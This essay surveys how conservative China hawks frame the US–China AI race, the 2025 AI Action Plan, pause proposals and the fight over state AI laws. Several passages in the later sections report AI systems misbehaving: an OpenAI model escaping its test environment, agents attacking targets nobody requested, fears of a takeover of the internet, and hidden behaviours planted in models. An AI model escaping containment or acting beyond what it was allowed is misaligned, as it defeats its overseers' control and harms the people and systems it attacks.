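# How conservative China hawks frame the US–China AI race and AI safety regulation

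## The China hawks and the 2025 AI Action Plan

In American politics, a China hawk is someone who sees the Chinese Communist Party as the main threat to the United States and favors a confrontational policy toward it. Most China hawks are conservatives, although distrust of Beijing is now common in both parties. Over the past decade they have applied this view to artificial intelligence (AI), describing US–China AI development as a race in which the leader gains lasting military, economic or political power.

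Much of the conservative argument in Washington about AI regulation starts from the AI race with China. Many on the right believe that safety rules, or a halt to development, would give China the lead. Others agree that the US is racing China but still want the government to test frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and to tighten security at the laboratories that build them. Both camps found support in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025.

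People who describe a US–China AI race differ on what winning it means. Hal Brands (2025), in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, defines the race as "the competition to reach and exploit breakthroughs in artificial intelligence", which are two different achievements. Some hawks care most about which country first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match human thinking in general, because they expect the winner's advantage to last. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has defined winning by market share, saying it means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". An October 2025 article on the website of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), warned that Beijing is not trying to build the best AI and could win by spreading cheap, efficient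 systems around the world.

Policy depends on how one defines winning the AI race. If winning means reaching AGI first, a few months' delay at American laboratories could be decisive, and so could denying China the chips it needs. If it means gaining market share, a law that slows a few frontier laboratories matters less, and selling American chips abroad can seem like a way to win.

### How the idea took hold in Washington

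In July 2017 China's State Council announced its goal of making the country the world leader in AI by 2030. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) takes this announcement as its starting point. American defense and technology circles noticed at once, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race idea. Companies soon began citing competition with China in their own interest. In Senate testimony in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned that restricting work on facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones.

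Hostility to China had older sources. Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, says these include the hacking of the federal government's personnel office, the theft of American companies' intellectual property and Chinese conduct in the South China Sea. The pandemic added another. In May 2020 House Republicans formed a China Task Force, but the technology section of its report dealt mostly with Chinese 5G phone networks and listed AI among the "technologies of tomorrow". The House created its Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023, just as AI was becoming front-page news. Kuntz, a technology-policy consultant who is wary of the hawks, thinks this timing shaped everything that followed. She writes that officials acknowledge AI's risks but almost all consider losing to China the greatest one, though they rarely spell out what an AI-equipped China would do.

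In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, told Congress that the United States was unprepared and called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. According to Transformer, after the release of ChatGPT some Biden officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would stay ahead.

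The Trump administration continued to treat AI as a race with China. Earlier, the race had been an argument for restricting Chinese access to technology, and the administration now also used it to argue against restricting American companies. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Sacks said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

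Democrats also talked about beating China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes both remarks, argues that the arms-race framing has led to domestic regulation being sacrificed. The conservative press can describe the stakes in even stronger terms. In March 2026, a Washington Examiner commentary, *America's AI race against China gets a boost* (2026), called them "nothing less than freedom itself". Cabinet members were still talking about an arms race that summer. Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum insisting that the United States cannot lose "the AI arms race", next to one of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing China as substantially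 behind.

Critics doubt that such a race exists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that the story of a Chinese sprint toward superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A Transformer article that draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote documents well how companies invoked China to lobby for contracts and against rules. That evidence concerns the lobbyists and does not settle what Beijing intends, and the article acknowledges that some advocates of the race are true believers with legitimate concerns.

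### Three groups on the right

Security hawks work at the Hudson Institute, FDD, the Center for Security Policy and on the foreign-policy side of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), where Brands is a fellow. The policy they favor most is export controls. David Feith (2026) devoted his Senate Banking Committee testimony for Hudson, *AI and the American Dream*, to competition with China and the importance of these controls. Nury Turkel, another Hudson scholar, had linked the two in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* after DeepSeek's success. Export controls heavily regulate American companies, so a security hawk can dislike state AI laws without objecting to government power over the industry.

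The R Street Institute and AEI's technology scholars oppose AI safety regulation on free-market grounds. R Street credits America's dominance in digital technology to "permissionless innovation", which means letting people build and sell new things without first getting official approval. For these writers, China is a further reason to oppose regulation, alongside competition, consumer choice and free speech.

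America First and social conservatives also want to win the race, but they ask what AI will do to American families. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, promises in its AI program to free developers from "a burdensome regulatory regime". The program also includes investigating chatbots that scammers use and keeping AI from stripping workers of the dignity of work. AFPI's separate security program belongs with the hawks who warn about AI itself. Parts of the Heritage Foundation, whose technology office is called the Center for Technology and the Human Person, share the concern for families.

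These groups fit individual authors better than institutions, because an author seldom speaks for the whole institution. At Heritage, Jeff Smith and Burack (2025), in *Securing America's AI Edge*, placed AI at the center of a "New Cold War" and called for updated chip controls, an argument Hudson could also have published. A month later, their colleague Wesley Hodges praised the Action Plan for its attention to working families. AEI has both technology scholars who were pleased with the administration's approach and Brands, who thinks the administration is squandering its best weapons against Beijing.

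### What the Action Plan contains

Trump ordered the plan in his first week back in office, and three of his advisers signed it: Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio as national security adviser. The plan, *Winning the Race* (White House, 2025), opens with the claim that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it compares the contest to the space race. Its stated reason for racing is that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. That is closer to Sacks's definition of winning than to one based on reaching AGI.

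*America's AI Action Plan* makes more than ninety recommendations, according to Brandt, Duffy and Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations. The White House's official web page for the plan groups them under three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security.

Most of the deregulation is in the plan's innovation pillar. The White House tells federal agencies to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment", and tells the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under Biden. It also wants agencies that award AI-related funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate", and to limit funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. The plan also protects states' right "to pass prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but contains no test for telling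 a prudent law from a burdensome one.

The infrastructure pillar would exempt many data centers from full environmental review, open federal land for building them, and keep existing power plants running. Under the diplomacy pillar, the government would promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications, to allied countries.

The safeguards sit among all this, and there are more of them than the plan's reputation would suggest. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has the text:

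- **Model testing.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, is to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It is also to examine Chinese models for hidden backdoors and for censorship.
- **Interpretability.** The White House concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain a particular output. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is to run a program on understanding and controlling such systems and on making them harder to trick.
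- **Biosecurity.** Institutions that take federal research money must buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The plan calls for enforcement here, in place of voluntary promises.
- **Export controls.** Officials are to explore using location features on advanced chips to catch smuggling, to write new controls on components of chipmaking machines, and to press allies to follow, with tariffs if need be.

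Apart from the biosecurity rule, the domestic safeguards are mostly tasks for the government. CAISI tests models "in partnership with" their developers, but no provision requires a company to hand over a model or covers what happens if a test finds something dangerous.

### How the right received it

Free-market groups welcomed the plan. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* took it as a sign that "the freedom to innovate and invest is the key to winning". R Street's main objection was to a requirement that the government buy only models free of "ideological bias", which it considered unnecessary regulation. AEI's *The AI Action Plan* (2025) noted approvingly that the plan was no "risk-first governance plan" and, borrowing a colleague's phrase, called it "proactionary rather than precautionary". The Foundation for American Innovation's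 *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) called it "a giant leap in the right direction".

Security hawks were more critical of the plan. Writing for FDD, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery and his colleague Leah Siskind called it "vague, contradictory, and at odds with reality in important ways", but credited it with acknowledging the power and opacity of the most advanced models (Montgomery and Siskind, 2025).

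Brands went further in August 2025, writing that the United States was ahead but in a perilous position, in part because Trump "is gutting policies that might hold Beijing back". A translation of his column, Asia Business Daily's *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*, cites three decisions. Trump had put planned updates to the chip controls on hold because he wanted a trade deal. He had let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, which gave the government a reason to want more such sales. He had also agreed to large data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where China might gain indirect access to the hardware. Trump's aides answer that selling chips widely strengthens American influence.

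Brands objects mainly to what the administration was doing while it published the plan. The plan itself clearly states the hawks' position that denying adversaries advanced computing power is "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Smith and Burack, who wanted more than enforcement, had urged the administration in June to write a better replacement for Biden's rule on worldwide chip exports, which it had just rescinded. The plan does not include one. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Trump's AI Action Plan Belies Contradictions Between Innovation and Security* (2025) identifies a tension in the plan itself between spreading American AI as widely as possible and keeping the best of it from rivals.

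People who worry about AI's dangers also liked parts of the plan. The day after publication, the White House issued *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a press release that collects endorsements and includes no critics, though the endorsers had different priorities. NetChoice, a technology trade group, praised the government for planning to help where it can and "otherwise, get out of the way". Anthropic, an AI developer that often warns of catastrophic risks, welcomed the "strengthening" of safety testing and asked for strong export controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* listed "interpretability and safety standards" among the plan's main elements.

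Supporters of speed and supporters of safeguards could both cite the AI Action Plan because it justifies safeguards as ways of winning. It supports interpretability research because the Pentagon cannot rely in battle on a system whose behavior nobody can predict. It supports testing American models because they are the most advanced, so the tests give a "preview" of what adversaries will soon have. Readers who care only about beating China can accept these reasons, while those who fear the technology still get the research and testing. The two groups would conflict only if a test showed that a model should be held back, and the plan does not say what should happen then.

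Commentators disagreed most about the clause on state funding. Weeks earlier the Senate had voted 99–1 to strike a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after 17 Republican governors and more than 40 state attorneys general opposed it. Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025) quotes Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, as saying that the clause "amounts to a workaround" of that defeat. Charlie Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls the clause a wise rejection of the moratorium's "maximalist position". It adds that it was hard to identify much AI-related federal money going to states, so the threat to withhold it was weak. R Street considered the clause consistent with the moratorium but too weak to replace it. It wanted Congress to override the states by law,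 because more than a thousand AI measures were pending around the country and a future president could undo this one's orders.

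## The case that a pause or state AI laws would help China

Conservatives who oppose an AI pause and those who oppose state AI laws reason about China in much the same way. Marc Thiessen, a former speechwriter for President George W. Bush, made the argument in a Washington Post column in September 2026. Arthur Herman of Hudson and J. Michael Waller of the Center for Security Policy had already made it at greater length. In its strongest form it has four steps:

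1. AI will decide which country dominates militarily and economically.
2. Better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up.
3. The Chinese government wants to dominate AI and will not stop because Washington does.
4. Each American delay is therefore a Chinese gain, and possibly a permanent one.

### Which steps are argued and which are assumed

Herman spends most of a 2024 essay, available from the Hudson Institute, on how China uses AI. He describes a network of more than 500 million surveillance cameras, the checkpoints where police scan Uighurs' faces in Xinjiang, and the Chinese military's work on drone swarms and faster battlefield decisions. These examples are good evidence that Beijing values AI for control and war, but weaker evidence for the first step, that AI will decide which country dominates. Waller mostly assumes that step. In his 2025 Washington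 Examiner op-ed, *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate*, he predicts that the AI race will affect Americans more than the nuclear arms race or the space race did. In his report "Code and Country", which The Center Square summarizes in *‘Code and Country’ report urges stronger U.S. response to China’s AI ambitions*, he adds that China could use AI dominance to control supply chains and set the world's technical and ethical standards.

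Thiessen (2026) points out in *The AI danger that matters most?* that the United States could close a missile gap during the Cold War by building missiles faster. He thinks AI is different because each generation of models is used to build the next, so the country in front also improves faster. He takes the point from Chris Brose, president of the defense technology company Anduril, who said that such a lead may be "never recoverable". Anduril sells AI-driven weapons, which gives Brose a commercial interest in speed, but AI developers who want to slow down describe the same feedback loop.

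Thiessen's mechanism works only if the country that is behind cannot simply copy the leader. The Daily Caller article on FDD's website that warned about cheap Chinese AI describes the contest as a fight rather than a race, with size mattering more than speed, because Chinese companies re-engineer American breakthroughs and sell them at low cost. Its example is DeepSeek's use of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If copying works this well, a lead would be harder to keep than Thiessen implies, for China as well as the United States.

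Herman bases the third step on China's record. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Less than two months later Beijing announced its 2030 goal, and Herman writes that President Xi Jinping has since set aside $150 billion for it. Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt hoped that both countries might accept limits on AI, as nuclear powers did on weapons. Herman considers that hope illusory, partly because China has used international standards bodies to promote its own norms for facial recognition. Leaders of the Hoover Institution's Prosperity Program similarly object that advocates of regulation assume "the world will pause while America debates". They recall that China resisted railroads and factories in the nineteenth century and lost wars and territory as a result.

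Beijing would therefore be unlikely to stop merely because Washington had. But Herman's evidence about Chinese ambitions does not show whether Beijing would accept a mutual limit that each side could verify.

The fourth step is mostly assumed. Waller writes that every American delay helps Xi but does not estimate by how much, so his argument applies equally to two weeks of safety testing and an indefinite ban. The effect of a delay depends on its length, the size of the American lead and how much Chinese developers rely on American models to make progress.

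Waller accepts that AI "can easily get out of control" and that licensing and government review before release would be normal ways to limit its dangers. But he thinks the United States can no longer risk such measures, because a Chinese victory would be worse.

### From the pause letter to the data center moratoria

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. China was then one objection among several. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that a slowdown would damage national security, politicize AI and drive talent out of leading companies. He also asked what proof would be enough for work to resume, and feared that politicians would extend the delay indefinitely. Three members of a commission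 on AI competitiveness replied in *Stop the AI Pause* (AEI and R Street Institute, 2023). They took AI's potential effects on society and security seriously but thought a pause had significant drawbacks and risks of its own. A year later Herman made China the main objection, writing that Beijing had been preparing an AI-dominated future while American activists called for a moratorium.

The institute's next major appeal, an October 2025 statement, went further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, so the proposal had some support on the populist right. Waller's op-ed, published a month later, did not mention the statement, but its claim that America had "no option but to advance as quickly as possible" rules out any such ban.

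In 2026 the argument shifted from AI models to data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to freeze construction of AI data centers above 20 megawatts, with no end date. Nathan Leamer, head of the advocacy group Build American AI, responded in the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* (2026). "A moratorium does not pause AI. It pauses American AI," he wrote. He noted that in 2025 China added generating capacity equal to 40 percent of the American grid, and that its local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for AI data centers using Chinese chips, while local opposition in the United States had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in two years.

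Leamer's figures support the claim that China can build power plants and data centers quickly, but not his further claim that it will absorb every megawatt America forgoes, since its local governments were expanding anyway. A freeze in one state might also send a project to another state. The argument is stronger against a national freeze like the one Sanders proposed, because both countries need computing capacity and such a law would cap it only in America.

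Some Democrats agreed, including Sam Liccardo, a congressman from California. In *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), he responded to Sanders by warning that slower innovation would let China write the rules for the next century. He also wanted his party to deal with job losses from automation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a moratorium on data centers that summer. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Bret Swanson (2026), who directs the Heritage Foundation's technology center, called it the latest in a series of misguided ideas. As evidence, he cited two new Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which he said nearly matched the best American ones at lower cost. He wrote that China had "nearly caught up" and that Xi had just ordered full speed ahead.

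Swanson's claim makes the race look closer, which makes the fourth step more urgent. But it also weakens the second step, because if Chinese companies could close a nine-month gap, as Swanson believes, then being behind is not permanent.

He also had an objection unrelated to China. He suspected that Anthropic and its allies wanted regulatory capture, with rules that would protect one or two leading companies from newer rivals. He also thought that good AI could counter bad AI. He noted that when an internal OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the company used GLM 5.2 to repel it.

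### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

Six weeks after Swanson's article, the leaders of several American AI companies asked to slow down. Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause earlier in the year. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned that antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to one. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a fuller plan.

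*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier development without halting it, in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like employees have, to check its safety practices. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

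He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thought the 2023 pause proposal had made little sense because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

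Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that America led China and he wanted to keep it that way. He called the companies' fears a hoax and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026) reported his remarks in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

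Thiessen's column followed on September 17, with a subheading warning against a "nuclear-style freeze". Another commentator, Elliot Leavy (2026), also sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei had not asked for a freeze, and the objection applies most to the second step of his plan, which could limit companies in democratic countries before Beijing had agreed to anything. Outside evaluators need not slow a company much, and the third step would include China.

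Thiessen and Amodei both believe that AI is starting to improve itself. Thiessen concludes that the United States must not lose even a short lead, while Amodei concludes that developers could lose control of their systems unless they take more time. They disagree about which danger is greater and whether a slowdown could preserve the American lead, as Amodei says it would. Chinese experts quoted by Qi seized on Amodei's claim about the lead. They saw both slowing down and refusing to slow down as ways of holding China back, a view that would make Beijing harder to recruit for Amodei's third step.

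Sacks objected on different grounds, accusing Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. But he also said he would support any company that chose to slow down because it found its unreleased models frightening, and told the companies to stop pretending they needed permission to do so. Bronwyn Howell, a technology scholar at AEI, likewise wrote in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026) that AI leaders should look for solutions within their own companies before turning to politicians.

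This position is hard to reconcile with the fourth step of the argument. If every American delay helps China, a voluntary delay at a leading laboratory helps it as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Sacks and Howell are better understood as objecting to government control of the pace, while Waller and Thiessen object to the loss of time itself.

Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. In late November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and he proposed principles for legislation. Another reply to the September call, AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), argued for a slowdown on the condition that China also holds back.

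### State laws and the fight over preemption

The argument against state AI laws is that complying with dozens of different ones would cause American developers many small delays while Chinese developers moved ahead. The proposed remedy is preemption, a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

Adam Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at R Street, made this case to a House subcommittee in May 2025, in *Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*. He said that European rules and the "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state mandates were squeezing American innovators. He asked the members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions and compliance requirements. He said Congress should impose a "learning period" moratorium on state AI laws, as it had done in 1998 for discriminatory state taxes on internet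 commerce.

Thierer argued that this would not leave consumers unprotected, because laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products already cover many AI harms. He also cited Democrats who shared his concern, including Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed a major AI law and then called for Congress to override it.

Thierer's evidence that a patchwork is costly comes mainly from Europe, where he believes regulation ruined the technology sector. He relies largely on assertion and on other writers, including Herman, for the link to China. He also worries most about small companies, but the frontier models on which Thiessen's race depends come from a handful of very large laboratories that can afford lawyers. Thierer's argument is stronger if winning means spreading American products around the world, since start-ups build many of those products.

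House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July 2025. Supporters continued to argue that state laws would help China. Days after the Senate vote, a commentary in Townhall (2025) warned that the United States would quickly surrender its lead under a "Balkanized regulatory structure." The Action Plan's clause on state funding was a milder attempt to limit state AI laws.

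On December 11, 2025, Trump tried again to curb state AI laws, this time by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. The order cited the race with foreign adversaries as a reason. But a president cannot repeal state laws, so the laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

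The administration proposed a light-touch national framework in the spring of 2026 but soon seemed to have doubts. By late May, according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug". In June Trump signed an order that left government review of new models voluntary. Garekar writes that the White House also blocked two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks that month because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because no federal AI safety law existed. In the R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI is still missing* (2026), Thierer called the result "the worst of all worlds", in which the executive branch makes arbitrary decisions and Congress is unable to act.

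The main attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws has been the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 296-page draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Some on the right dislike what it would put in place of those laws. The Pelican Institute, a free-market group in Louisiana, complains in *Real Action on Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the draft copy some of the most zealous state rules and leave the limits of state power unclear.

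As of early December 2026, preemption is still a proposal, and California and New York both have laws that impose safety and transparency duties on frontier developers. The debate has also widened to the industries that use AI. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in these industries is as important as managing the risks of frontier models.

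### Dorsey's reply from the right

Autumn Dorsey, who works in Swanson's center at Heritage, believes preemption could itself help China. Her *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (2025), published five days after Trump's order, argues that the race depends on whose people use AI as well as on who develops it first. Beijing can order its citizens to adopt the technology, while Washington has to persuade them. She cites surveys in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful. In another survey, 81 percent of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its use.

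On this view, overriding state laws without replacing them would slow adoption and deprive the country of the productivity that makes AI worth having. States were already responding to chatbots that encouraged self-harm or produced sexual content for minors, and Dorsey did not want Congress to remove those protections without offering a substitute. She compares preemption without standards to Section 230, a federal law that shields internet platforms from liability for what users post. She blames that law for leaving social media companies unaccountable.

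Her evidence on trust is suggestive but limited. People who tell a pollster that regulation would increase their trust may not use AI more once it passes, and the gap between the two countries could have many causes besides law. Her examples also concern consumer harms, so they offer little evidence on whether rules for frontier laboratories would slow the development of new models.

Dorsey would accept preemption of state AI laws if Congress passed federal standards first. Thierer also wants a national framework, but he would block the state laws while Congress works on it, because he thinks existing law can deal with most harms in the meantime.

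## The hawks who also warn about AI

Dorsey wants safeguards because people will not use technology they distrust, while other conservatives want them because they think the most advanced AI could be dangerous whoever builds it. These conservatives agree with Thiessen and Waller that China must not win the race, and they favor deregulation in many areas. But they do not believe an American victory alone would keep the country safe.

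### Beall's two races

On June 25, 2025, a month before the Action Plan, Mark Beall told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, "We're not in one AI race with China – we're in two." Beall is head of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The first race is for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and he thinks the United States can win it. The second is toward superintelligence, and he said it "cannot be won – only survived". He warned that superintelligent systems in hostile hands or without guardrails could destroy electrical grids or develop incurable viruses.

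Beall recommended that the United States "protect, promote, and prepare". Protecting meant stopping Chinese military researchers from buying, stealing and downloading American technology. Promoting meant deregulation, faster adoption by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and selling American AI to allies before they had to turn to Beijing. To prepare, he wanted Washington to be open to narrow talks with China about superintelligence. If the two countries could find adequate ways to verify compliance, he thought "maybe there could be a deal". His model was the way the superpowers stepped back from nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

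The same companies compete in both races, often with the same models. Commercial success pays for the chips and researchers that bring superintelligence closer, so Beall's second recommendation works against his third. He did not say when a useful product becomes a step toward superintelligence. Without a dividing line, a treaty covering the second race would also restrict part of the first.

Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* covers the questioning at the same hearing. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values" and asked whether pursuing safety might make America lose the race. Thomas Mahnken, president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, was more worried about moving too slowly. He feared Americans would tie themselves "in knots" over everything that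 might go wrong, and he suspected nobody in China was having a similar conversation.

Beall answered the worry about overregulation by pointing to nuclear power, which he said the country lacks largely because regulators overcorrected. He argued that sensible federal guardrails now could prevent a similar overreaction to AI later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that an accident without a federal framework in place would bring extreme rules. This argument gives hawks who want AI to advance quickly a reason to support some regulation. Nuclear power is an awkward precedent, though, because the industry already had a federal licensing system when the Three Mile Island accident hardened opinion against it in 1979.

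Mahnken's suspicion about China is only partly right. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out that Chinese developers must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering an AI service to the public. More than 700 large models had been registered by the end of 2025. Much of this review concerns political content, so it is evidence that Beijing will make companies wait, but not evidence that its officials worry about superintelligence.

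### AFPI's security program

The fullest program from this camp is the *America First AI Agenda*, published in 2026 by the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump. The agenda rejects both "onerous regulations" and acceleration "without any guardrails". It also uses nuclear power as a warning, but it blames environmentalists for the industry's decline and does not suggest that earlier safeguards would have saved it.

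Several of the agenda's proposals would give the government a larger role. AFPI wants Congress to authorize and fund CAISI, with a mission limited to innovation and national security. It also wants a crash program to detect and assess AI projects in hostile countries, and action to "neutralize the threat" where necessary. It would "require or incentivize" AI companies to publish information about evaluations of their systems and significant security incidents. Some of the state laws that other conservatives want to override impose similar transparency duties. In *National Framework Will Help Ensure American AI Dominance* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood, AFPI's director of AI policy, praised the national framework that the White House proposed in March, partly because it would "preserve key areas of state sovereignty".

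Mahmood set out the security case in May, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he wrote that releases of new models "are now national security events". He started from five premises:

1. AI is gaining military and other security-related abilities at a pace nobody can predict. It may be able to speed up weapons research with little human help in one year or in ten.
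2. Nothing guarantees that America will stay ahead. Slow energy permits and cumbersome government purchasing could squander its lead.
3. Defenders may not keep up with attackers. Making a deadly virus in a laboratory will probably cost far less than defending against one.
4. Advanced abilities spread quickly. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, take an average of three months to catch up with the frontier.
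5. American AI is vulnerable to theft and sabotage. No major company can reliably keep a sophisticated foreign government from stealing its best models, and a thief could easily remove the safeguards. Adversaries could probably also plant hidden behaviors in American systems.

Only the second premise is about losing the race. The others would worry Mahmood even if America were well ahead. The last two imply that the lead is dangerous, because adversaries may soon have whatever American laboratories invent. A hawk who accepts these premises has reason to care about how well a laboratory guards its models, as well as how fast it builds them.

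Mahmood's strategy has four pillars. The first is awareness. The government should hire people who understand AI, follow its abilities in real time, and assign agencies to test frontier models independently. The second is leadership, through faster adoption, domestic production of drones and robots, and deregulation of AI infrastructure. The third is denying the technology to adversaries, through better protection against espionage and stronger export controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing. He also wants the means to track and potentially disable foreign projects that develop dangerous capabilities.

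The fourth pillar is preparing for AI-enabled threats. It includes plans for responding to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a demand that foreign adversaries prove, "using technical verification methods", that they are not using AI to threaten American lives.

That demand differs from the deal Beall had in mind. Mahmood asks adversaries to account for how they use AI but not to cap how powerful it becomes, and he does not offer to limit American development in return. Beijing would have little reason to agree unless Washington offered or threatened something. The America First Policy Institute does not oppose negotiation, however. On the day Mahmood's paper appeared, it published a commentary praising Trump for discussing guardrails with Xi on biological, nuclear and cyber risks.

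Mahmood's premises are also in some tension with his third pillar. If open-weight models catch up in three months and neither companies nor governments can limit their use, denying China access to American models will delay it only briefly. Mahmood would presumably answer that defenders need even a brief delay to repair their systems. In its agenda, however, AFPI also asks the government to help developers of open-source AI, which could shorten the delay.

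Mahmood calls on the government to reject the "safetyism" and "doomerism" of earlier approaches, which he says would have overregulated AI. He does not define either word, but his recommendations suggest which measures he would accept. He supports strong measures against foreign governments, terrorists and criminals, but proposes no limit on what American companies may develop. The dangers he describes come almost entirely from people misusing or stealing AI. He comes closest to Beall's fear of the technology itself when he warns, in one sentence, that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could suffer a "large-scale malfunction" as people give them more important work.

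*To Regulate AI, Follow the Cfius Model*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed that AFPI republished, proposes regulating AI on the model of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). This group of federal agencies examines foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks, and the president can block a deal on its advice. The op-ed praises Trump for removing red tape but warns that advanced models are already carrying out cyberattacks and may soon help to develop biological and chemical weapons. CFIUS is a convenient precedent for conservatives because it judges individual cases on security grounds rather than writing rules for a whole industry, though it is still a form of government review that companies cannot ignore.

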